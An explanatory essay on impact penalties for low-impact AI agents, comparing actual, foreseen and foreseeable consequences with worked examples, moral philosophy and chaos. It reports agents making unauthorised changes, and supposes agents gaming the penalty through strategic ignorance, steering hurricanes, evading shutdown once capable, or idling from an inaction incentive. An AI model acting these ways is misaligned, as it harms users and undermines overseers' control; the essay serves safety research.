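# Foreseen, foreseeable and actual consequences as the basis of an agent's impact

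## Three ways to count an agent's consequences

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's task score in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. An agent here is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a cleaning robot or a language model that works through someone's mailbox. The penalty is meant to make the agent finish its job without doing much else, and researchers call an agent that works this way a low-impact agent. Designers must first decide which effects the penalty covers. They could count the effects that actually followed, the ones the agent expected, or the ones a competent predictor would have expected in its place, and the resulting totals can differ tenfold for a single act.

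Designers want low-impact agents because a goal, as usually stated, leaves out nearly everything they care about. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that an order to filter the spam from an account is compatible with shutting down the internet, and that an order to cure one person's cancer is compatible with killing her and destroying every cell in her body. The usual remedy is a list of exceptions (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), which has to grow as the agent becomes more capable. *Low impact*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues against relying on such a list because deciding which parts of the world matter is a complicated and fragile value judgement, and the list will miss whatever its writers overlooked. An agent that disturbed less of everything might not need the list. Impact may also be easier to teach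 than value. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, observe that people with opposing moral views would agree that an invasion is a large event but disagree about whether it is a good one. Both advantages are hopes that nobody has proved.

Small versions of this failure already occur in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, and the share drops to 4.1% on tasks with a clear request. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent does what the user asked but also deletes unrelated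 files or weakens access controls. The visible success makes the damage easier to miss. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for its models, OpenAI tells the assistant to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and an impact penalty is an attempt to express that aim mathematically.

### The penalised score

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's total score as

U = u − μR

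where u is the task score, R is the impact penalty and μ (the Greek letter mu) is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty against the task. The agent takes the action with the highest U. Naiff and Goel trace the same form through several later proposals, and Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, still use it for language-model agents, with other letters. In the original version u has a ceiling and R has none. Without the ceiling, a large enough gain on the task could pay for any amount of change to the world.

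Choosing the penalty weight μ is difficult. If it is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty doesn't restrain the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that a designer can safely start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. The designer might spend a million steps in the range where the agent does nothing, then skip over the safe range and into the dangerous one with the next step. In some settings there may be no safe range.

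*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a milder form of the trade-off in experiments where language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the favours set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% compared with 77.5%, so part of the reduction in harm came from doing less.

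### What goes into R

All the difficulty is in specifying R, which Naiff and Goel split into a baseline, a measure of difference and a prediction. A designer has to specify all three before the formula yields a number.

The baseline is the course of events with which the agent's effects are compared, usually what happens if it does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as the frequent choice in work on side effects. But "doing nothing" has several readings. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the agent never came on. To give that world a real probability, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Naiff and Goel go through the alternatives and find trouble with each:

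- If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent has a reason to undo changes that other people make.
- If it is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to reverse its own earlier acts, whatever harm the reversal does.
- If it is a world in which the agent simply stops now, a self-driving car halfway round a bend gets a crash as its baseline.

The measure turns the gap between two courses of events into a number. At the level of atoms, every act changes everything. Arbital gives the example of a twitching thumb, which very slightly moves atoms on the far side of the galaxy. A penalty that counted such changes would be saturated, meaning so near its maximum for every act that it no longer affects the choice. Designers therefore use coarse-graining, which describes the world by chosen broad variables and ignores finer detail. Armstrong and Levinstein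 imagine millions or billions of variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a much shorter list, set by contract: financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments, security permissions and production systems.

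Any list of this kind has to rely on somebody's view of what matters, even though much of the appeal of low impact was that it would avoid this. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument by Armstrong about an agent whose acts slightly unbalance the Earth and so, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison.

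An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict what will follow from an act. The model can be part of the agent or separate from it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studied the separate kind, a simulator that an agent can consult before acting, and found that many language-model agents made little use of it even where it improved their foresight.

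A world model usually predicts a probability distribution rather than a single future. The distribution is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 100%. The expectation is the average of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a bet that pays 10 with a probability of 30% and otherwise nothing has an expectation of 3, although it never pays 3.

Prediction matters so much here because parts of the world are chaotic. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one later, so even very good measurements cannot support a long-range forecast. People call the resulting difference a butterfly effect, after the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat leads to a hurricane a year later.

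In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an agent makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election and serves apricots instead of biscuits. Partly for that reason, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they hold that it should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close. Nobody there could have worked out in advance which food favoured which candidate. They therefore look for changes that someone could predict before the event (*ex ante*), and Naiff and Goel likewise want R to cover only predictable impact. But one forecaster can predict changes that another cannot, so the penalty depends on which forecaster is chosen.

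### Actual, foreseen and foreseeable impact

Let x be the quantity that the measure tracks and b its value in the baseline. Below, vertical bars denote absolute value and E denotes expectation.

Actual impact = | x in the record − b |

Foreseen impact = | E(x) in the agent's world model − b |

Foreseeable impact = | E(x) in the reference model − b |

All three measures compare an outcome with the same baseline and differ only in where the outcome comes from. Actual impact uses what happened, as found after the event. Foreseen impact uses what the agent's own world model predicted when it acted. Foreseeable impact uses what a stated reference model would have predicted from the information available at the time. The reference model is a predictor other than the agent's own, such as an engineer's software, a panel of experts or a second AI system.

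The figures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A maintenance agent for a town's water mains has the task of flushing a pipe to clear out sediment. The flush may stir up deposits and foul the water of 100 households, either all of them or none. If the agent leaves the pipe alone, the water stays clean, so b is 0. The chance of fouling is 2% under the agent's world model and 20% under a competent engineer's model, given the same readings.

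Foreseen impact is then 0.02 × 100, or 2 households, and foreseeable impact is 0.20 × 100, or 20 households. Actual impact will be either 0 or 100 households. The foreseeable figure of 20 is an average over many flushes. If the engineer's model is right, about 200 of every 1,000 such flushes would go wrong and foul the water of 100 households each, for a total of about 20,000, or 20 per flush.

Suppose that the flush is worth u = 10 and that doing nothing scores 0. The total score U for flushing then depends on the standard and on the weight:

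| Standard | R (households) | U at μ = 0.1 | U at μ = 1 | U at μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | 2 | 9.8 | 8 | −10 |
| Foreseeable | 20 | 8 | −10 | −190 |
| Actual, water stays clean | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual, water fouled | 100 | 0 | −90 | −990 |

When the impact penalty has a weight μ of 1, an agent penalized for foreseen impact flushes the pipe, but an agent penalized for foreseeable impact does not. At 0.1 both agents flush it, and at 10 neither does. The choice of standard changes what the agent does only when μ is between 0.5 and 5, so a designer cannot set the weight first and choose the standard later.

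The formulas use averages to keep the arithmetic short, so they can miss changes in risk. An act that replaces a certainty of ten fouled supplies with a 10% chance of a hundred doesn't change the average. A designer who cares about that difference can compare whole probability distributions instead. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's versions, R is the largest gap, over all coarse-grained states of the world, between a state's probability with the agent on and its probability with the agent off. Any of the three sources can supply the outcome for this kind of comparison too, with the record treated as a distribution that puts 100% on what happened.

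Most of the proposals above penalize foreseen impact, even if they don't use that term. Armstrong and Levinstein have the agent calculate R with its own probability estimates. Naiff and Goel consider this unavoidable because every agent has to rely on an imperfect model of the universe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly defines a decision's expected harm under the agent's internal model and relative to a baseline decision, though it measures harm rather than change in general.

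In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's versions, the agent estimates what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would conclude from later evidence about whether the agent had ever been switched on. This version falls between two standards, because the ideal reasoner resembles a reference model but R uses the agent's own estimate of that reasoner's conclusion.

Arbital mentions a penalty on "foreseeable impacts" only as a possible fix for the problem of chaos. The penalty would count an aimed lightning strike but not the hurricanes that might follow years later. The entry also raises the worry that this might make it acceptable to release poisons as long as the agent doesn't know who will be hurt. An agent could then practice strategic ignorance, avoiding or destroying information because having it would put it at a disadvantage.

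### When each figure becomes available

The agent computes foreseen impact before it acts, while choosing what to do. Unless the designers have the agent log its forecast, it may be impossible to recover the 2% afterwards, because the agent's world model changes as it learns.

Foreseeable impact can also be calculated before the act by anyone who has the reference model and the readings from the pipe. An auditor can calculate it years later if somebody kept those readings and the auditor leaves out anything learned since.

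Actual impact can be measured only after the event, and even then the record shows the state of the water after the flush but not what it would have been without one. In the pipe example, this baseline, b, is plainly 0. But if a neighbouring main had burst the same night, somebody would have to estimate how many households would have had foul water anyway. So actual impact also depends on a prediction of the baseline.

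The difficulty is smaller during training, because the designers can simulate the day with the flush and then again from the same starting point without it. This gives them an observed x and an observed b. If they also save the agent's forecast and the reference model's forecast, they have all three figures at the end of each practice run. How well those figures apply to a real town depends on how closely the simulator matches the town's pipes.

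In real use, a penalty for actual impact arrives too late to change the act that incurred it and can only shape later ones. An agent that plans ahead and knows the penalty is coming has to rely on a forecast instead, and the forecast it has is its own estimate of 2 households. Penalties for actual and foreseen impact therefore have the same effect on that decision, and they differ only after the water has turned out clean or contaminated.

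A good record does not measure impact, either. The test in *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses only the record. A program replays the agent's changes and compares them with a list of permitted ones. An unauthorised reply to a customer counts against the agent whether or not it harmed anyone, because the test measures compliance, not how severe the consequences are. To find the actual impact of the flush, somebody would have to test the water in the 100 households and decide how long to keep counting, since an illness might not show until weeks after the taps ran clear.

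## Which standard suits which purpose

Flushing the water main can raise three questions. Beforehand, somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. Afterwards, the town may want to know whether it would have been better off leaving the pipe alone. And if 100 households had foul water, the residents will ask whether anyone is to blame. A figure for foreseen, foreseeable or actual impact can be right for one of these questions and useless for another.

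Moral philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether to count the consequences that happened or the ones that somebody could expect. Most of the argument concerns consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The same choice arises for an impact penalty, although the penalty adds up change of any kind rather than good and bad results.

Objective consequentialism, the standard version, holds that the right act is the one that has the best consequences (Hájek, *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, 2024). This corresponds to actual impact. Subjective consequentialism uses the expected value of the consequences instead. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves takes the probabilities from the agent's own beliefs at the time of the decision, which corresponds to foreseen impact. She notes that one could also use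 the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports, which corresponds to foreseeable impact if the reference model gives those probabilities.

### The case for actual consequences

The English philosopher G. E. Moore defended the objective version in 1912. Broad (1914) compared Moore's theory with Bertrand Russell's, which uses probable consequences, and found Moore's simpler but harder to believe at first.

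Accidents pose a problem for Moore's theory. If a man studies his options carefully and picks the one that the evidence favours, but something he couldn't have foreseen makes it turn out worse than the alternative, the theory implies that he acted wrongly. Moore admitted that this may sound outrageous, but answered that people confuse acting wrongly with deserving blame, and that the man did only the first. To Moore, saying that someone deserves blame is a claim about a second act, blaming him, and blaming a careful man would do no good.

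The objection is harder to answer while the man is still choosing, because it seems that he ought to take the option the evidence favours. Moore replied that an adviser is entitled to tell him so, because the statement is very probably true, even though it may turn out false. Moore also accepted the odd result that a man who ignores the evidence and gets lucky has done the right thing and deserves severe blame for it.

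In 1973, J. J. C. Smart called an act "right" if it in fact has the best results and "rational" if the agent's evidence favours it. A walker who crosses a recently inspected bridge acts rationally, even if the bridge collapses under her and crossing it was therefore wrong.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, went further and separated the criterion of a right act from the procedure for choosing one. He defined subjective consequentialism more narrowly than Greaves does, as the view that people should try to work out, at every choice, which act would do the most good. His objective consequentialism sets only the test for a right act and leaves open how people should think. Often they do better without calculating. In an emergency, someone who stops to weigh the consequences may act too late, and a timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose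 his nerve.

Railton recognised that a habit of helping promptly will sometimes lead a person to do something that a moment's thought would have prevented. He held that the habit may still be the best one to have, because people without it would do worse overall, but that the misguided act is still wrong. In his extreme case, a demon punishes humanity unless people follow Kant's ethics. An objective consequentialist would then have reason to become a Kantian, and even to make everyone forget consequentialism, although it would still be true.

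Railton's separation is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can calculate actual consequences in time to use them, but it isn't a reason to prefer actual consequences to expected ones. Railton wrote in a note that he could have made his main arguments with expected value, since calculating need not lead a person to the act with the highest expected value. The separation works with any of the three standards. For instance, the designers of a low-impact agent could judge its habits by their actual impact over many practice runs and still give it a simpler rule to follow at work.

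An actual-consequence criterion may also require things that nobody can do on purpose. Mason discusses the example of a beginner playing chess against Karpov, the former world champion. Some sequence of moves would beat him, and she is physically able to make each one, but she doesn't know which moves they are. Mason concludes that physical possibility is too weak a limit on what a moral theory can require people to do.

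### Jackson's drug case

The best-known argument against guiding a choice by actual consequences is in Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for her patient, John. Drug A would relieve his illness without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Donald Regan had earlier described a case with the same structure.

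Suppose that partial relief is worth 70, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000. Jill gives each of the two possibilities a probability of 50%, so drugs B and C each have an expected result of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450. The last column of the table shows how far each drug falls short, on average, of the best one available.

| Drug | Result if B is the cure | Result if C is the cure | Expected result | Expected shortfall |
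|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 550 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 | 550 |

Jill should obviously give drug A, even though she knows that either B or C would do better. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, she knows that giving A is wrong.

Moore's reply to the earlier objection fails in Jill's case. He said that an adviser may recommend the option that the evidence favours because it is probably the best one. The evidence favours drug A, but A has no chance of being the best drug, while B and C each have a 50% chance. A doctor who tried to maximise her chance of doing the objectively right act would pick B or C and kill half of her patients.

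An actual-consequence theorist can reply that some wrong acts fall further short of the best result than others. Drug A always falls short by 30, while Drug B falls short by nothing half the time and by 1,100 the other half, an average of 550. Someone who cares about results will accept a small, certain shortfall to avoid an even chance of a disaster. Railton made a related point when he wrote that the frequency of right acts settles the matter only where the stakes are equal each time.

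This reply explains why Jill should give A, but it uses the other side's method. Whichever drug is best, it is worth 100, so a drug's expected shortfall is 100 minus its expected result, and the drug with the lowest expected shortfall has the highest expected result. Jill should therefore give A under either theory. The theories differ on whether giving it counts as right.

Michael Zimmerman argued in 2008 that giving the partial remedy must be right, because a conscientious doctor would give it and a conscientious doctor doesn't deliberately do what she knows to be wrong. Defenders of actual consequences reply that a conscientious person may knowingly commit a minor wrong rather than risk a grave one. They disagree about whether conscientious people try to minimise the number of wrong acts they commit or the harm they can expect to do. Somebody who must program an agent can use only the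 second aim, whether or not the resulting act counts as right.

### Whose expectation counts

Jackson used the agent's own probabilities. Zimmerman used the evidence available to the agent, and in 1981 Bart Gruzalski had defended a version he called foreseeable consequence utilitarianism. In the original drug case, all three approaches lead to drug A because Jill's beliefs match her evidence.

Jill's beliefs and the evidence within her reach support different choices if John's file is lying unread on her desk and shows that drug B would kill him. She still assigns a probability of 50% to each possibility, so drug A has the highest expected result based on her beliefs. Based on the file, drug C is the best choice, because it is worth 100, while A is worth 70 and B is worth −1,000. Reading the file would raise the result she can expect from 70 to 100, so it is worth up to 30 to her.

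The evidence-based version seems fairer to patients, since a doctor can't lower the standard by leaving files unread. But it is hard to say which evidence counts as "available". The file on the desk surely counts. What a colleague could say over the telephone may count, and so may a laboratory test that takes a week, depending on how ill John is. The law of negligence faces a similar problem, and anyone who specifies a reference model will have to decide which evidence to include.

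Feldman, in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006), doubts that switching from actual to expected utility helps people choose. He argues that to rank acts by expected value, an agent must first find the expected value of each act, which takes even more work than predicting what will happen. Greaves replies that the agent needs only the difference between two acts, so it can leave out everything that is the same under both. An impact penalty already works this way because it measures a difference from a baseline, but it still needs a model that can find the differences that matter.

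### Cluelessness

In the cases so far, we eventually learn the outcome, such as whether John recovers or dies, and it can settle whether the act was right. But objective consequentialism counts all consequences until the end of time, and James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves people clueless about which acts are right.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out Lenman's argument. Many acts affect who comes to exist. A killing does so directly, and a trivial act can do so through the chain of events it starts. The people who exist as a result have effects of their own, so the consequences multiply in ways nobody can trace, and the foreseeable ones are a tiny part of the total. If the total decides whether an act is right, almost nobody can tell whether any important act is right. Lenman tests this on Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust,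 which changed who came to exist afterwards on an enormous scale. A consequentialist would have to call the wrongness of that decision nearly unknowable. But Hitler clearly acted wrongly, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

Greaves considers two ways to rescue judgements about actual consequences, and rejects both. One holds that an act's effects fade with distance, like ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. Smart endorsed this view, and Moore had suggested something close to it in 1903. Greaves replies with the example of a person who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child later that day, and the delay is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then a consequence of stopping to help, and much of it will matter more than one safe crossing.

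The second rescue is that, although the distant effects are large, the good and bad ones cancel. Greaves uses a random walk, a sum of independent steps that are equally likely to go up or down, to show that they don't cancel well enough. If each effect is worth either +1 or −1, the sum of 100 effects is typically about 8 away from zero, and the sum of 10,000 is about 80 away, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. She therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act has better actual consequences than another.

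Expected consequences fare much better. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. If having that dictator has value v and the probability is p either way, the contribution to the difference in expected value is pv − pv = 0. Each unknown effect cancels out separately, however many there are, so only the foreseeable ones decide the choice. The formula for foreseen impact has the same property because it averages the possible outcomes before comparing them with the baseline.

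Greaves counts even an unlikely effect as foreseeable, for this purpose, if there is clear reason to think the choice changes its probability. For example, an explosion with a one-in-a-million chance counts if one act raises that chance to two in a million.

Lenman anticipated this answer and objected that it needs the principle of indifference, a rule for giving possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. The rule contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. For example, the probability that an unseen book is red would be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if the options are ten colours. Greaves agrees that the unlimited rule is false, but points out that medical statistics depends on some version of it. She admits that nobody has yet found the right restrictions. She relies instead on the symmetry of the two stories about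 the dictator, which is convincing for a pause on the way home but less so for acts where the stories differ.

According to the MIT notes, Lenman also objects that a consequentialist's only reason for deciding by expected value is that doing so actually leads to better results, which he thinks nobody can know. One reply in the notes is to make expected value itself the criterion of rightness, so that it needs no support from actual results. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown replies to Lenman by arguing from statistical theory that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if no one can be sure that any single act will.

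### When the unknown effects don't cancel

Greaves thinks a different kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness, is a genuine problem. In such a case, there are reasons to expect one act's indirect effects to be systematically better than another's and reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The usual calculation counts the deaths the nets prevent among young children. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both because they will have children of their own and because parents have fewer or more children when fewer die. People seriously dispute whether a larger population is good or bad, and the effect could outweigh the lives saved. Outside funding of health services may also make governments less inclined to provide them. None of these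 arguments is cancelled by a matching argument in the opposite direction.

Suppose an act has a direct benefit of 10, and two defensible models put its indirect effects at +40 and −40. The total is +50 on the first model and −30 on the second. Averaging them to get +10 means giving each model a weight of one half, but there is no reason to choose those weights over others.

Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position has no single set of probabilities, and holds several sets at once. She then compares three rules for choosing:

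- Under the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every set. Here both acting and refraining are permissible.
- Under the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any set. Here neither is.
- Under the third rule, which she finds the most promising, it is indeterminate which of them is permissible.

None of the three determines what the person should do. She thinks the third comes closest to explaining why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

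Philosophers disagree about how much trouble this causes. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the line between simple and complex cases doesn't hold, and that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes. Greaves herself points out that choosing a degree course or giving up caffeine has the same structure as the complex cases, and few people are much troubled by those choices. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Doubts about whether we can know the external world don't show that there isn't one, and ignorance of consequences likewise doesn't show that they don't determine what is right. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, similarly holds that the question of what matters comes before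 the question of whether anyone can reliably track it.

These last replies defend actual consequences as a definition of the best act, but they don't make the definition easier to apply, even in hindsight. A historian in the year 3000 would still not know most of the effects of a 20th-century decision, or any of the effects the alternative would have had.

One option is to count fewer effects. The MIT notes describe a narrower idea of causation, in which a chain of consequences stops when another person makes a voluntary choice. Someone who sells a steak knife would then not be the cause of a stabbing. The notes object that this may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism, since the reasons for relieving a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it. The cut-off would be even riskier in an impact penalty, because an agent could avoid the penalty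 by persuading people to do the damage.

### Moral luck

Moore's separation of wrongness from blame works well for the careful man with bad luck. It is harder to say what careless people deserve.

Suppose two engineers in neighbouring towns each flush a main like the one in the earlier example, without checking the readings. Both guess that the chance of fouling is 2%, but the readings would have shown it to be 20%. The water stays clean in the first town, while all 100 households in the second get foul water. Foreseen impact (2 households) and foreseeable impact (20) are the same for both engineers, and only actual impact differs.

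Most people would blame the second engineer more, even though the two behaved identically and the difference between them came from the state of the pipes. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed such cases in a pair of papers in 1976, and Williams named them moral luck. Nagel's example is a driver who has neglected his brakes and cannot stop when a child runs into the road. Another driver with equally bad brakes meets no child and gets home safely. Nagel saw a conflict between the conviction that people should answer only for what they control and the conviction that they must also answer for what they actually did, which seems to include the results. He didn't think either was easy to give up.

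Those who keep the first conviction say both engineers deserve the same blame. They explain the harsher reaction to the second as a mistake or a side effect. The foul water exposed a carelessness that stayed hidden in the other town, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). Moore's view of blame also supports blaming them equally, because if blame is meant to change what people do next, both engineers need the same correction.

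Those who hold the second conviction can point to criminal law, which usually punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. Williams resisted the idea that responsibility is just a matter of fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing. He may owe the family an apology or help without deserving any blame. A town could likewise reprimand both engineers equally but have the second engineer's firm pay for bottled water.

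### What each purpose calls for

To guide a choice, a designer needs an expectation of the consequences and has to decide whose expectation to use. The agent's own forecast is always available, but the reference model's is available only if somebody consults it in time. Philosophers also disagree about whether averages capture everything that matters in a risky choice. Martin Peterson has proposed treating risk as a separate dimension of an act's value. Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk*, argue that this removes none of the major problems they find in the objective and subjective versions of consequentialism.

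Actual consequences are the natural standard for ranking acts in hindsight, as long as somebody fixes an end date and a list of what to count. But a ranking omits the sizes of the results, which can be dangerous if it is then used to train an agent. In Jill's case, drug A comes second whether B or C is the cure. A trainer who rewarded only the drug that proved best would never reward A, and would reward B and C half the time each. If the trainer instead rewarded each drug by the value of its result, the average rewards over many patients would approach 70 for A and −450 for both B and C, and the agent would learn to give A.

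Judging blame by foreseeable consequences has the advantage of treating the two engineers alike while still holding both responsible for the readings they ignored. Judging it by foreseen consequences would hold them responsible only for the 2 households they had in mind, so their carelessness would count in their favour. Not everyone thinks this is a mistake. Zimmerman ties what people ought to do to their evidence, but ties blame much more closely to what they believed. In his view, ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for it, and that blame must trace back to an earlier act they believed was wrong. An engineer who skipped the readings out of laziness, knowing better, would be to blame, but one to whom it never occurred that the readings mattered might not be. Philosophers who think people must answer for what they should have noticed consider this far too lenient.

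## Calculating impact when small causes have large effects

The obvious measure of impact, how far the world ends up from the baseline, does not work in a chaotic system because a sneeze and an explosion can leave the world equally far from that baseline.

### How a tiny gap fills the scale

A one-line rule can produce chaos. One logistic map, for example, repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994.

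If two runs start 10^−10 apart, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step. This is because if x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. After 33 steps the error has grown about 8.6 billion times and the gap is of order 1, which is as large as it can get. Starting the runs ten billion times closer together, at 10^−20, only delays this until about step 66.

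From then on, the two runs are effectively unrelated. The distance between them varies from step to step, but its average over many starting points is 4/π², or about 0.41. Two runs that start a thousandth apart reach the same average sooner.

Now let x describe the weather, and suppose that anything an agent does nudges its starting value. Arbital describes a penalty proportional to the expected distance between the outcome of the agent's policy and the outcome of doing nothing. After fifty steps, this penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 0.41 for any other policy. Suppose a careful way of doing the task nudges x by 10^−10 and is worth 0.9, while a reckless way nudges it by 10^−3 and is worth 1.

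| Act | Task score u | Penalty R | U at μ = 2 | U at μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful way | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Reckless way | 1 | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.23 |

No value of the penalty weight μ makes the agent choose the careful way of doing the task. The careful and reckless ways carry the same penalty, so the reckless way always scores 0.1 higher. Changing μ only affects whether the agent acts, and it stops acting when μ rises above a little under 2.5.

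### Too much caution, or none

At the higher weight, the agent does nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, call this an inaction incentive. ("Impact regularizer" is another name for an impact penalty.) They argue that in a chaotic environment the agent will stay idle unless the weight is small, and that a small weight may allow the side effects the penalty was meant to prevent.

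How much this matters depends on which acts have chaotic effects. The penalty blocks ordinary work if the agent sets off chaos just by moving about, but it blocks little useful work if only firing a weapon does so, because few tasks require that. Lindner and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse as agents get better at prediction, since an agent with a powerful physics engine can predict more of each act's consequences. They don't recommend weakening the engine, because an agent needs good predictions to avoid side effects.

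At the lower weight, the agent takes the reckless way. Arbital calls this chaotic permissiveness. If every act will rearrange the atmosphere anyway, the agent loses nothing by rearranging it to suit itself, for example by causing a hurricane on purpose.

Testing may not reveal the problem. During training, an agent might have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty would work as intended. Later the agent might learn enough physics to realise that everything it does affects everything else. The penalties for all its actions would then reach the maximum at once, perhaps after the agent had become too capable for anyone to switch off.

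The same fault would make an impact measure useless as an alarm, even if operators used it only to decide which plans to inspect or veto and didn't subtract it from any score. Arbital's *Safe impact measure* points out that if the world contains even one sufficiently chaotic process, a sneeze produces a very large expected shift in the motion of atoms. Every plan would therefore set off the alarm, so it wouldn't help operators identify the dangerous ones.

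An agent might also try to remove the chaos. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent that builds a weather-control system during its first task so that its later tasks no longer disturb the weather. With a saturated penalty, building the system incurs no larger penalty than any other act, and it lowers every later penalty.

### Choosing variables for the weather

Two of Daniel Filan's test cases for impact penalties concern chaos. In both, an agent has to cool a data centre.

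In the case called Chaotic Weather, the agent can do nothing, cool a building in the normal way, or cool it more efficiently by bringing on an ice age. Normal cooling and the ice age disturb the molecules of the atmosphere by about the same amount, so an impact measure based on the positions of molecules gives them about the same score. A measure based on average temperatures distinguishes them, because normal cooling leaves a region's average temperature about where it was, while an ice age lowers it by several degrees.

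The Chaotic Hurricanes case is harder. Anything the agent does changes where hurricanes form, but the total number stays roughly the same. If the agent cools the data centre normally, most of them hit empty land. It could instead steer them into industrial countries, wrecking their economies so that they emit less greenhouse gas and the data centre is easier to cool. Suppose there are ten hurricanes a year and one hits a city on average, but the agent could steer all ten into cities.

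| What the measure compares | Normal cooling | Steered hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| The track of each hurricane | Near the maximum | Near the maximum |
| The number of hurricanes in a year | 0 | 0 |
| The expected number that hit cities | 0 | 9 |

The variables have to be coarse enough to leave out the tracks and fine enough to include the cities. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, suggested on the AXRP podcast that the description should be as coarse as possible while still separating outcomes that people value differently. If people prefer green vases to red ones, the description should include the vase's colour but not the positions of its molecules. She doubts that any useful impact measure can be independent of human values, and she would put those values into the choice of variables. She hopes that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable variables by itself,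 though she had not tried to build such a measure.

Lindner and colleagues have two doubts about coarse-graining. First, a capable AI might need to change its variables to improve its predictions, and its designers would then lose control of how coarse the variables are. Second, chaos also affects variables that people care about. Whether it rains on a given wedding is a coarse fact, but it may depend on whether somebody sneezed a year earlier. If R compares the two histories day by day, it will be saturated even with a sensible list of variables.

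### Comparing probabilities

The remedy is to average before comparing, as the formulas for foreseen and foreseeable impact do. Arbital's formula instead finds the distance between the two outcomes in each possible history and then averages those distances.

In the logistic map, the calculated impact depends on whether we average before or after taking the difference. If the agent knows the starting value to only four decimal places, the average of x after 50 steps is 0.5 with or without a nudge, so the difference between the averages is 0. But the average size of the difference between the nudged and un-nudged values is 0.41.

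Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same idea to whole distributions:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

X means the AI came on, and ¬X means it didn't. V is one combination of values for all the coarse variables, and the maximum is over all such combinations.

Without coarse-graining, the formula would be at its maximum from the start. An exact description of the world either includes a running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero under one of X and ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein rule out a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for the related reason that it becomes infinite when an outcome possible under one distribution is impossible under the other.

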